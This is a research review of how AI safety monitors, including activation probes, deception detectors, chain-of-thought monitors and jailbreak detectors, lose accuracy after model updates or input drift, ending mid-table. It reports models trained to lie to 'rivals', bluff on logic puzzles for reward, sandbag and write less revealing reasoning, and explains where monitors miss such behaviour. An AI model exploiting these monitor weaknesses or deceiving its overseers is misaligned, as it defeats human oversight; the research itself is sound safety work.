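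A probe's direction can be off by quite a lot without lowering its AUC much. If the probe is 30 degrees away from the safety direction, the gap between the two classes along the probe's direction shrinks to cos 30°, or 87%, of its full width. When the scores in both classes are normal with the same spread, this lowers an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87.

On the distilled models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation between classes, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the rotation alone. A probe ignores movement perpendicular to its weights, and part of the rotation was probably in such directions. He treats this pattern as exploratory because it rests on only four models.

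Independent noise does not fit the formula, because it displaces each prompt differently, so two prompts that started close together can swap places in the ranking. Noise widens the spread of scores within each class, but it averages out over many prompts, so the safety direction hardly rotates. In the noise experiment, the ranking reportedly collapsed even though the average direction should have stayed almost the same. Under distillation, the direction rotated by over 30 degrees, yet the ranking survived. The angle between two safety directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

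Noise can also do more damage because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A fitted probe may put large weights on directions with little variation, since even a tiny consistent difference there helps separate the classes. Equal noise in every coordinate swamps those differences.

A shared change can still be harmful. The random rotation in the Civil Comments experiment applied to every comment, but it could have turned high-variance directions unrelated to toxicity into the ones the classifier relied on. Fine-tuning seems less arbitrary. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Under distillation, they rotated about as much as the safety direction did, so the change in the safety direction was not unusual.

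### The ranking survives but the threshold does not

A deployed monitor flags prompts that score above a threshold, so raising the constant w·c + b pushes some harmless prompts over the threshold.

Tsatsos's probes raised more false alarms after the monitored models were distilled, even though no AUC on OR-Bench fell by more than 0.015. He tested the probes on the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, using the default threshold, a logit of 0. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The false alarm rate was already high on the base models because nobody had tuned the threshold.

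Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran a test closer to normal use. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a public successor. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell to half or less in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test.

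With 100,000 harmless requests, the worst case would produce about 15,100 false alarms instead of 1,000. If harmless scores are roughly normal, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would cause this. Shire and Kim found that the change was usually about this simple. Using only the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, they reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of a larger set of 63 tests, and in 77.3% of the 22 tests where the rate had clearly moved.

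An operator would soon notice fifteen times as many false alarms, but may assume that a drop in the probe's flags means the traffic contains less to flag.

After a model is updated, its activations can shift across a probe's fixed decision boundary even though the classes remain separable. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples. Frozen probes kept AUCs of 0.750 to 0.995, but at the old threshold their accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of 72 tests. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also describes this pattern in models fine-tuned against a probe. A developer can often correct for such a shift by resetting the threshold.

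### Updates that damage the ranking

Updating a model can also worsen a probe's rankings. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the probes' AUCs before and after twelve kinds of update. The 2,520 completed tests covered four monitoring tasks, six layers and five versions of each probe.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the probes' median AUC by only 0.002 to 0.006, depending on the method, and drops of at least 0.05 were rare. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights, lowered the median by about 0.037. QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model, lowered it by 0.057. After these kinds of fine-tuning, AUC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the tests and ended below 0.70 in about one in seven.

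Duan and Tsatsos mostly agree on the XSTest prompts, which both used, although their results seem to conflict at first. In Duan's tests, the damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, 57% of the tests of probes for personal information showed a drop of at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for probes that separated XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts. Even if all the XSTest drops came from fine-tuning, only about 12% of the fine-tuning tests on that task were affected.

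The difference between tasks may come partly from the training data. Some of Duan's fine-tunes taught the model to rewrite text without personal information, which may have changed the activations that the privacy probes read. Duan also tested probes at fixed depths throughout each model, while Tsatsos picked the layers that worked best on the base model.

A small fall in AUC can come with a larger fall in the share of harmful requests a probe catches. For Duan's harmfulness probes, the median fall in AUC was 0.024, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. Resetting the threshold to the same false-positive rate would not have recovered those missed requests, because the probes had become worse at ranking harmful requests above the highest-scoring harmless ones.

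The updated activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. When Duan fitted new probes to them in 42 tests, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. An affine map (a matrix and an added vector, like M and c above) fully restored their performance in all nine cases he tried. He fitted the map by comparing the old and new activations for the same inputs, which needs no labels. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the loss, so the training had also stretched or skewed the activations.

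Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can leave activations almost unchanged. In his earlier run, Tsatsos found that models trained this way had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 with their base models, and that AUC changed by at most 0.002. He points out that testing a probe on a model that has barely changed can't show whether the probe still works after a model changes more.

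Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a clearer decline in a model that was learning to code by reinforcement learning. Each prompt paired several names with tasks and then asked for the task that belonged to one name. The probe had to read the right task from the activations, not detect misbehaviour. During training, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of probes refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792.

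Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss. The other half may remain because the model kept less of the information, or kept it in a form that a linear probe detects less well. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that their figures cannot separate these causes. Their result differs from Duan's, where refitting recovered almost all of the loss, so a developer cannot assume that a refitted probe will be as good as the original.

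### Moving a probe to a different model

A developer may also replace a model with an unrelated one. If the new model's activations have a different number of coordinates, the old probe cannot work on them without some translation. Alpman and Altun tested a simple translation on six models from four families. They ran the old and new models on the same 600 unlabelled sentences, found the rotation that best matched one set of activations to the other, and applied it to the probe.

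On tasks where the label depends only on the prompt, the moved probes usually kept 94% to 99.5% of the AUC above chance of a probe fitted to the new model. On XSTest, for example, their typical AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.98 for a probe fitted directly. On TruthfulQA, where the task is to tell true statements from false ones, the figures were 0.82 and 0.87.

These results are for a very simple probe, whose weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Logistic regression probes did worse on XSTest, with an AUC of 0.91. The gap was much wider at a false-positive rate of 5%, where the simple probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts and the logistic regression probes caught 51%.

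Alpman and Altun trace part of this loss to the weights a probe puts on directions in which activations hardly vary. When they gradually reduced these weights, the share of its above-chance AUC that a probe kept on the updated model rose from 28% to 86% on TruthfulQA. This fits the explanation of why independent noise can be so damaging. The probe that worked best on the original model was not the one that transferred best, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy on the current model may end up with a probe that works poorly after an update.

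Alpman and Altun tried more flexible maps, including neural networks, to convert the new model's activations back into the old model's. On ordinary sentences, these maps reproduced the old activations more closely than the rotation did, but probes moved with them ranked prompts worse on all four main tasks. The maps achieved their closer fit partly by shrinking directions that matter little in ordinary text but that the probes needed.

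Thresholds again caused problems, but mostly because the prompts had changed rather than the model. Alpman and Altun chose a threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from an unrelated dataset. At that threshold, the moved probes flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts, and even probes fitted directly to the new model flagged 27%.

The moved probes did worst at predicting sycophancy, meaning whether a model would change its answer to match the user's opinion. Their AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.78 for probes fitted to the new model. Part of the loss came from the labels, because models differed in which prompts made them change their answers. For a monitor of this kind, replacing the model can change the correct label for the same prompt, and realigning the activations cannot correct for that.

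## Deception detectors when the signal changes its meaning

Predicting sycophancy was hard partly because the correct labels changed with the model. This problem is worse for deception detectors. While a model is honest, its answers match the truth, so a probe trained on honest examples may be detecting either the truth or the answer the model is about to give. Once the model starts to lie, the two differ, and a high score may mean the opposite of what it meant before.

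### Fitting a deception probe

A deception probe needs contrasting examples, so the researcher instructs a model to be honest in some runs and to deceive in others, records the activations, and fits a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues did this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Their probes reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception held out from training, according to Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026).

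Transfer can be much weaker than that. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used four of the same datasets with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had GPT-4o label each roleplay response as honest or deceptive, dropped the ambiguous ones, and trained a probe on the activations averaged over each response. The probe's AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets of insider-trading scenarios, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained directly on the new scenarios reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception, but the roleplay probe used the wrong directions in activation space.

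A training label that records which instruction the model received may also differ from whether the model lied. Suppose a model never lies under the honest instruction and lies 89% of the time under the deceptive one. Labeling by instruction and labeling by lying then agree on 94.5% of the examples, the average of 100% and 89%. If the model always obeys both instructions, the labels agree on every example, and we cannot tell from the data whether the probe has learned to detect the instruction or the lie. In one control, Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no fact, so there was no lie to detect. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new episodes and wordings.

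### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu isolated the ambiguity in a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the bit, and supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, so here it should answer K to an ally and L to a rival. The letters change on every trial so that a probe can't succeed by reading the letter instead of the bit.

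Suppose we fit a probe on ally trials only, to read the true bit from the activations just before the model answers. On these trials the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so fitting a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels and produce the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete overlap of two labels "perfect aliasing".

On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the AUC for truth and the AUC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. Each AUC compares scores within pairs of trials that have different true bits. A higher score for the trial whose true bit is 1 counts towards the truth AUC, a higher score for the other trial counts towards the prescribed-answer AUC, and a tie counts half towards each. A truth AUC of 0.1 is therefore the same result as a prescribed-answer AUC of 0.9.

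### How honest data leaves the question open

A toy probe shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose the activations hold only two features, the true bit and the answer the model is about to give, each coded as +1 for 1 and −1 for 0. After training on honest trials, the probe has a weight of 1 on the first feature and 3 on the second.

| Model's behaviour | True bit | Planned answer | Logit | Probe's probability that the bit is 1 |
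|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | +4 | 98% |
| Honest | 0 | 0 | −4 | 2% |
| Lying | 1 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Lying | 0 | 1 | +2 | 88% |
| Always answers 1 | 1 | 1 | +4 | 98% |
| Always answers 1 | 0 | 1 | +2 | 88% |

Any two weights that add up to 4 give identical logits on honest trials, so no amount of held-out honest data could show which pair the developer has. Weights of 3 and 1 would have ranked the lies correctly. With weights of 1 and 3, the probe is wrong about every lie with 88% confidence. With all the weight on the planned answer, it would be wrong with 98% confidence, the same confidence it has on honest trials, as in the reversal described earlier.

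A lie detector might compare a truth probe's reading with the model's statement and flag any mismatch. If the probe tracks the model's planned answer instead of the truth, its reading will match the statement even when the model lies, so the detector will flag nothing.

### What happened in trained models

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game by rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. In the evaluation, the trained model answered falsely on every rival trial. Jayabahu then fitted one probe on ally trials and another on both kinds of trial, and tested both on the same held-out rival trials. The table shows the probes' AUCs for the true bit at the model's final layer, along with results for some of the other models.

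| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
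| Llama-3.1-8B, gives rivals a fixed answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, gives rivals a fixed answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first five rows, the ally probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards, which gave it a low AUC. The last column shows that a linear probe could still read the true bit from the same activations, so the low AUC was not caused by the model hiding the truth or no longer representing it.

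In the last two rows, reward training went wrong and the models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. The ally probes still kept a mostly correct ranking, as in the last two rows of the toy table. This is consistent with the probes following the model's own answer rather than the prescribed one, but Jayabahu's data are not enough to tell which answer they follow.

In the models where the ranking reversed, ally probes read the true bit perfectly at some earlier layer and reversed only at later layers, plausibly because the planned answer becomes a stronger feature as the model gets closer to giving it, and training puts more weight on stronger features.

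Reversing the sign of the ally probe's score would correct the ranking of lies but ruin the ranking of honest trials, so the operator would already need to know when the model was lying. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial uses a different direction from the ally probe's. In four reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.53 to 0.59.

The second probe had advantages that a real monitor may lack. It was fitted on 700 examples and the ally probe on about 350. The result shows that the truth was still readable, but because Jayabahu did not run the comparison with equal numbers, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The second probe also needed labelled lies, which a developer doesn't have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

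The game is narrow. Answers are a single token long, and the system prompt states the bit, so the second probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The ally probe's AUC fell to 0.374 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.285 in Qwen2.5-14B, while the second probe again reached 1.000. But those models lied to rivals on only 55% and 64% of trials, and reward training never made a model lie reliably in this version. Longer, less scripted deception remains untested.

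Taufeeque and colleagues found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) that general deception probes fell below chance after ordinary reward training too. Perfect aliasing could be one cause, but Jayabahu did not reproduce those failures, so this explanation has not been tested on them.

### When refitting makes things worse

In Duan's tests, refitting a probe after an update recovered almost all of the lost performance. That remedy depends on having labelled examples of both classes. A developer who refits a truth probe on fresh honest data alone could replace a working probe with a reversed one.

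Jayabahu showed this without changing the model. Llama-3.1-8B played the game under 15 system prompts that varied in how forcefully they told it to lie to rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference prompt and froze it, then fitted a new ally probe under each of the other 14. On rival trials, AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the refitted probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the frozen probe.

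Under the prompt with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so they would have looked equally good in a validation report based on honest data. When both were tested on the same rival trials, the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the frozen probe had one of 0.986.

The refitted probes could also have misled someone studying the model. Under two of the prompts, the model lied to rivals almost equally often (80.3% and 80.5% of the time), but the refitted probes' AUCs were 0.998 and 0.080. Someone who saw only those two AUCs might think the second prompt had made the model hide the truth. The frozen probe's results make it much more likely that the difference came from the fitting.

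Freezing a probe is not always safer than refitting it. When Jayabahu took probes fitted on both ally and rival trials of the original game and applied them to the version where the model has to infer the bit, their AUC fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on that version reached 1.000. Neither freezing nor refitting can replace a test on labelled lies from the conditions in which the monitor will run.

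### A frozen probe after reinforcement learning

A model may also learn to make false claims because its reward is badly designed. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model can answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. Answering "derivable" earns some reward even without a valid proof. On an underivable puzzle, this bluff is therefore always rewarded, while an honest answer is rewarded only if its list is correct. If the reward for bluffing is large enough, training turns a model that was almost always honest into one that calls nearly every puzzle derivable.

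Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe before this training and froze it. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the probe still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores of the underivable puzzles had risen. At the old threshold, the probe classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable, which is also what the models now answered. A monitor that compared the probe's output with the model's answer would have missed most of the bluffs in all ten models.

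The toy probe behaves this way when the model always gives the same answer. Both of its logits end up on the same side of zero, but in the right order. The puzzle results therefore resemble the threshold failures on successor models more than the ally probe's reversal. A developer with a few labelled underivable puzzles could largely correct them by moving the threshold.

In runs where the model ended up honest, the frozen probe classified 91% to 99.6% of the puzzles correctly at its old threshold, so reinforcement learning alone did not make the threshold fail. It failed in the runs where the model began to bluff, which are the runs where a deception monitor matters. The evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model and one type of puzzle, with the probe reading a single token position.

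### Monitors that read written reasoning

Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch its misbehaviour. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought relies on the model writing down the reasoning behind its actions. If an update leads the model to write down less of that reasoning, the chain of thought may still look normal, but that is weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

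*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores two parts of monitorability separately, each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the reasoning, which requires it to be in the language of the prompt. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step that person would need to reach the model's final answer. If the prompt is in English, a complete argument in Chinese scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

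A language model assigns the scores. Emmons and colleagues checked it by encoding some pieces of reasoning and deleting steps from others, and the relevant scores fell. They score only correct answers to hard problems, because the written reasoning on an easy problem may be a justification the model didn't need, and a wrong answer may come with muddled text because the problem was too hard.

Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged at least 97% of the maximum score for legibility and 95% for coverage. The benchmark problems gave the models no incentive to conceal anything, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may overstate how monitorable the models are in practice.

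### Monitorability moves with training

Reinforcement learning can make reasoning more informative at first. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following problems. They planted hints in test questions and had a separate language model judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers the judge catches by the share of uninfluenced answers it clears, so a judge with 80% on both gets 0.64.

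Within the first 300 training steps, this score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and +0.09. The early figures are probably somewhat too high, because Xiong and colleagues used the best score from that period. Models that got better at the tasks did not reliably become easier to monitor. When the researchers trained one of the models, Qwen3-4B, on science problems alone, its score fell substantially on code questions and on a sandbagging test.

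Training a model to reason briefly more clearly reduces monitorability. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter reasoning and combined Emmons and colleagues' two scores using their geometric mean. On hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. Further training, which rewarded reasoning that helps predict the model's output, recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

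Evidence from the largest models has become more worrying over the past year. In 2025, OpenAI had found no material decline in two large training runs. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, was also reassuring, finding that models had little control over how they wrote their reasoning and that further training reduced this control. This makes it hard for a model to leave out whatever would give it away.

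OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control, and that better text prediction during pretraining and some architecture changes let models do more without writing down any reasoning. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies, but by November it had come to expect models to become harder to monitor as they improve.

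Tests of recent models support the same conclusion. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in the forum post *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model did worse than earlier models on the company's standard monitorability evaluations. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release. It concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

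### The missing record of confidence

No published study appears to have tracked a reasoning monitor's confidence while the reasoning became less informative. Xiong and colleagues counted right and wrong verdicts. Anwar and colleagues used quality scores and, for a frozen monitor, recall and the false-positive rate. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) applied three fixed monitors to models before and after training, which would be a good way to track confidence, but it too measured only verdicts.

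The closest work, *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026), tests whether the confidence of a predictor trained on the steps of AI agents stays calibrated on a new agent system. The predictor estimates whether a task will succeed, not whether the agent is deceiving anyone.

Simple arithmetic suggests that a monitor's confidence would be a poor warning of change even if the monitor stayed perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its runs, its reasoning reveals this in 90% of those, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. In 100,000 runs, the monitor misses 100 cases, and a run with innocent-looking reasoning has a 99.9% chance of being harmless. After an update, the reasoning reveals only 40% of the misbehavior. The monitor now misses 600 cases, but the chance that an innocent-looking run is harmless has fallen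 only to 99.4%. A frozen monitor's confidence would not fall even that much, because the innocent-looking text is the same as before. This is a meaning shift, since the same text now comes from a misbehaving model about six times as often.

Verdicts can also change when nothing has drifted. *SIFT* (2026) studied detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. More than 80% of the instability in their verdicts came from randomness in sampling rather than from a shift in the data. A developer therefore has to run the monitor several times on the same transcripts and see how much its verdicts vary before attributing a changed verdict to an update.

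## Misuse and anomaly detectors over months and years

Most misuse detectors read text that users write, so they can go out of date even if nobody updates the monitored model. Measuring this requires attacks and ordinary requests with known dates, which AI companies rarely share because user traffic is private. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) therefore reconstructed ten months of traffic from public sources.

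### Ten months of jailbreaks

Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from dated posts on forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked these by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 or so by drawing ten a day from a list of 76 jailbreaks that users of one website had voted on, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-rising votes. The dates on these show when a jailbreak was popular on the website, not when anyone used it against a real system.

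Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of data, and then froze it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The researchers assume that a prompt's correct label never changes, so this is input shift. They also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector, so the miss rate could rise faster against attackers who do. The data are three years old, and jailbreaks and models have changed a great deal since, so the miss rate may rise at a different speed on current traffic.

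The study reports little about the detector's confidence. It plots the lowest score that any jailbreak received each day. That score fell gradually, but it doesn't show how confident the detector was across all its errors.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues then let the detector update itself. Each week, the current version labelled the new prompts. The researchers added these prompts to the training data, treating every label as correct, and trained the next version. After the first month, no human labelled anything. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, the frozen detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better. The threshold is imprecise, though, because 0.1% of the harmless requests is at most 20 prompts.

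An invented example shows why self-training depends on slow drift. Suppose jailbreaks have an average logit of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 0, and drift lowers the average by 0.5 a week. After six weeks, a frozen detector misses half the jailbreaks. A self-trained detector still labels 99.4% of the first week's jailbreaks correctly. If retraining on those labels brings the average back to 3, the detector starts the second week as good as before. But if the jailbreaks change suddenly and the average drops to −3, the detector labels 99.9% of them harmless, and retraining on those labels reinforces the error.

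The researchers found several ways to make self-training fail. When they started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the weekly retrained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false-positive rate. With monthly retraining it missed 4.4%, and with retraining every two months it missed 4.5%, the same as a detector that was never retrained. Retraining on human labels kept the miss rate at 0.4% or below on every schedule.

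Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about also went badly. It raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2% at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly above the frozen detector's 2.0%. Uncertain prompts are useful for a human to label, but they are the ones a detector is most likely to label wrongly. Piet and colleagues ran each of these variations only once, and the frozen detector's miss rate has a margin of error of 2 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

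### Checking what a jailbreak does

Their second detector uses the model's behaviour instead of the prompt's wording, and needs no training. It examines a prompt only if the model's reply was harmful. It then replaces the user's question with ten others that the model normally refuses, and flags the prompt if the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm.

On the 2023 data, the behaviour-based detector was less accurate than the self-trained one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreaks and 95.9% of those that had produced a harmful reply, while the self-trained detector caught 99.8% of all jailbreaks. But the behaviour-based detector did better on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the dataset. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks, while the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14%. A developer could therefore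 use the behaviour-based detector to find new kinds of jailbreak, then add them to the self-trained detector's training data.

Piet and colleagues report that the behaviour-based detector did not get worse over the ten months. However, it runs prompts on a small language model and uses a moderation classifier to recognise harmful replies, and both of these are also frozen. A jailbreak that works on the deployed model but not on the small one would go undetected.

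### Twelve years of Android malware

Security researchers have a much longer record from malware detectors, which also have to separate harmful items from harmless ones as attackers change their methods. For *LAMDA* (2025), Haque, Hossain and colleagues collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested them without updates on apps from later years. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a detector built from many decision trees.

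| Apps tested | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.741 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.780 |

The detector went from missing almost no malware to missing most of it, while its false alarms halved. An operator who judged it by complaints would have thought it was improving. The decline was uneven, since miss rates varied widely between years and AUC was slightly higher in the last period than in the middle one.

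Two papers give yearly figures for older detectors, but the figures differ on how fast performance declined. *Moirae* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the CL-Malware detector fell from 92% on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021, while *MARD* (2026) reports 71% for the same detector in 2021. For another detector, DroidEvolver, *Moirae* reports an F1 score of 60% in 2021 and *MARD* reports 14%. Both papers use the old detectors as a comparison for a new system of their own, so there was little reason to get the best possible performance from the old ones.

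F1 scores can also exaggerate the decline, because they depend on how common malware is. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on apps from 2013. LightGBM's F1 score, using features of each app's code and settings, was 92% on apps from 2014 but averaged 36% on apps from 2018 to 2025. AUC fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.84. Malware made up 55% of the dataset's apps from 2022 and 1.3% of those from 2025. A detector that always caught 90% of malware and flagged 2% of harmless apps would have an F1 score of 94% on the 2022 apps and 52% on the 2025 apps.

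Kamol and colleagues also found that the features of harmless apps had drifted further from their 2013 distribution than the features of malware had. A detector can therefore go out of date because ordinary software changes, even if attackers do nothing new.

### Why random splits hid the decay

Researchers often test a classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly splits a dataset at random into training and test parts. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) point out in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* that this inflates the scores of malware detectors because it mixes past and future apps.

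The malware family dnotua shows how much shuffling data from different years can affect a detector's test. The data of Kamol and colleagues contain 2 dnotua samples from 2013, 5 from 2014, 35 from 2016 and 3,547 from 2017, when the family made up 18% of the year's malware. A detector trained in 2013 could have learned from at most two samples. If a researcher had shuffled all the years together and trained on 80% of the apps, the detector would have learned from about 2,800 of the 2017 samples, and the test would have measured how well it recognises a family already in its training data.

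Smaller data leaks can remain even when researchers separate the years. Haque and colleagues held out December 2013 and December 2014 as their baseline and trained on the other months of both years. The detector had therefore trained on apps from 2014 before it was tested on apps from December 2013, so the 1.7% miss rate may be slightly too low.

Language models make it harder to keep knowledge from the future out of a test. The system in *Moirae* uses AI agents that need no training on labelled apps, and its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021. But a language model built after 2021 may have been trained on security reports about the same malware. Even with that possible advantage, the system detected only about 77% of the malware from 2021.

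### How sure the detectors were when they were wrong

The malware results so far measure errors and ranking, not confidence. In an appendix, Kamol and colleagues did examine classifiers' uncertainty about apps whose labels changed after the first antivirus scan. Classifiers were less certain about these apps in the early years, but the difference had nearly disappeared by 2023–2025, when there were few such apps. The researchers fitted new classifiers for each year, so this doesn't show how a frozen detector's confidence changes.

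Herzog and colleagues directly measured detectors' confidence on their errors. They trained ten detectors on Android apps from 2021 and followed them for 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, they updated the detectors with correct labels for 400 apps that the detectors had classified with low confidence. Every detector's F1 score still fell, by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month.

The researchers tested 16 ways of scoring confidence, four of them conformal. For each method, they looked at the 400 apps with the lowest confidence each month, about 12% of the total. Those apps accounted for 17% to 31% of the month's errors. That is better than choosing apps at random, but at least two-thirds of the errors were among apps the detector was more confident about.

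They also tracked the chance that a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a correct one. This is an AUC, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows six of the scores.

| Detector and confidence score | Errors among the 400 least certain apps | Chance that an error has lower confidence, first six months | Last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, class probability | 30.6% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
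| DeepDrebin, class probability | 30.3% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Random forest, class probability | 29.6% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| HCC, class probability | 27.4% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| HCC, comparison with similar training apps | 17.2% | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| CADE, distance from the class centre | 18.0% | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Thirteen of the 16 scores became less informative over time. The two HCC rows come from the same detector with the same verdicts, so whether confidence remained useful depended only on the choice of score.

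Like an anomaly detector, CADE scores an app as suspect if it lies far from the centre of every known class. Yet among the 1% of apps closest to a centre, 16.8% were misclassified, about twice the typical error rate across all apps. A detector that measures only unfamiliarity cannot flag misclassified apps that look typical.

F1 fell steadily only on this dataset. On three older ones, the detectors Herzog and colleagues tried declined only slightly, stayed level or improved. But confidence could get worse even when detection improved. On one of the older datasets, DeepDrebin's F1 score rose by 1.8 points a month with 50 new labels each month. Over the same period, the chance that an error had lower confidence than a correct verdict fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

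### From short inputs to long ones

A monitor can also fail abruptly because the developer changes the product, for instance by accepting much longer inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested this while building their probes for Gemini. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on requests embedded in large amounts of code. The harmless test inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens. The probes differed mainly in how they combined the scores of individual tokens.

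| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
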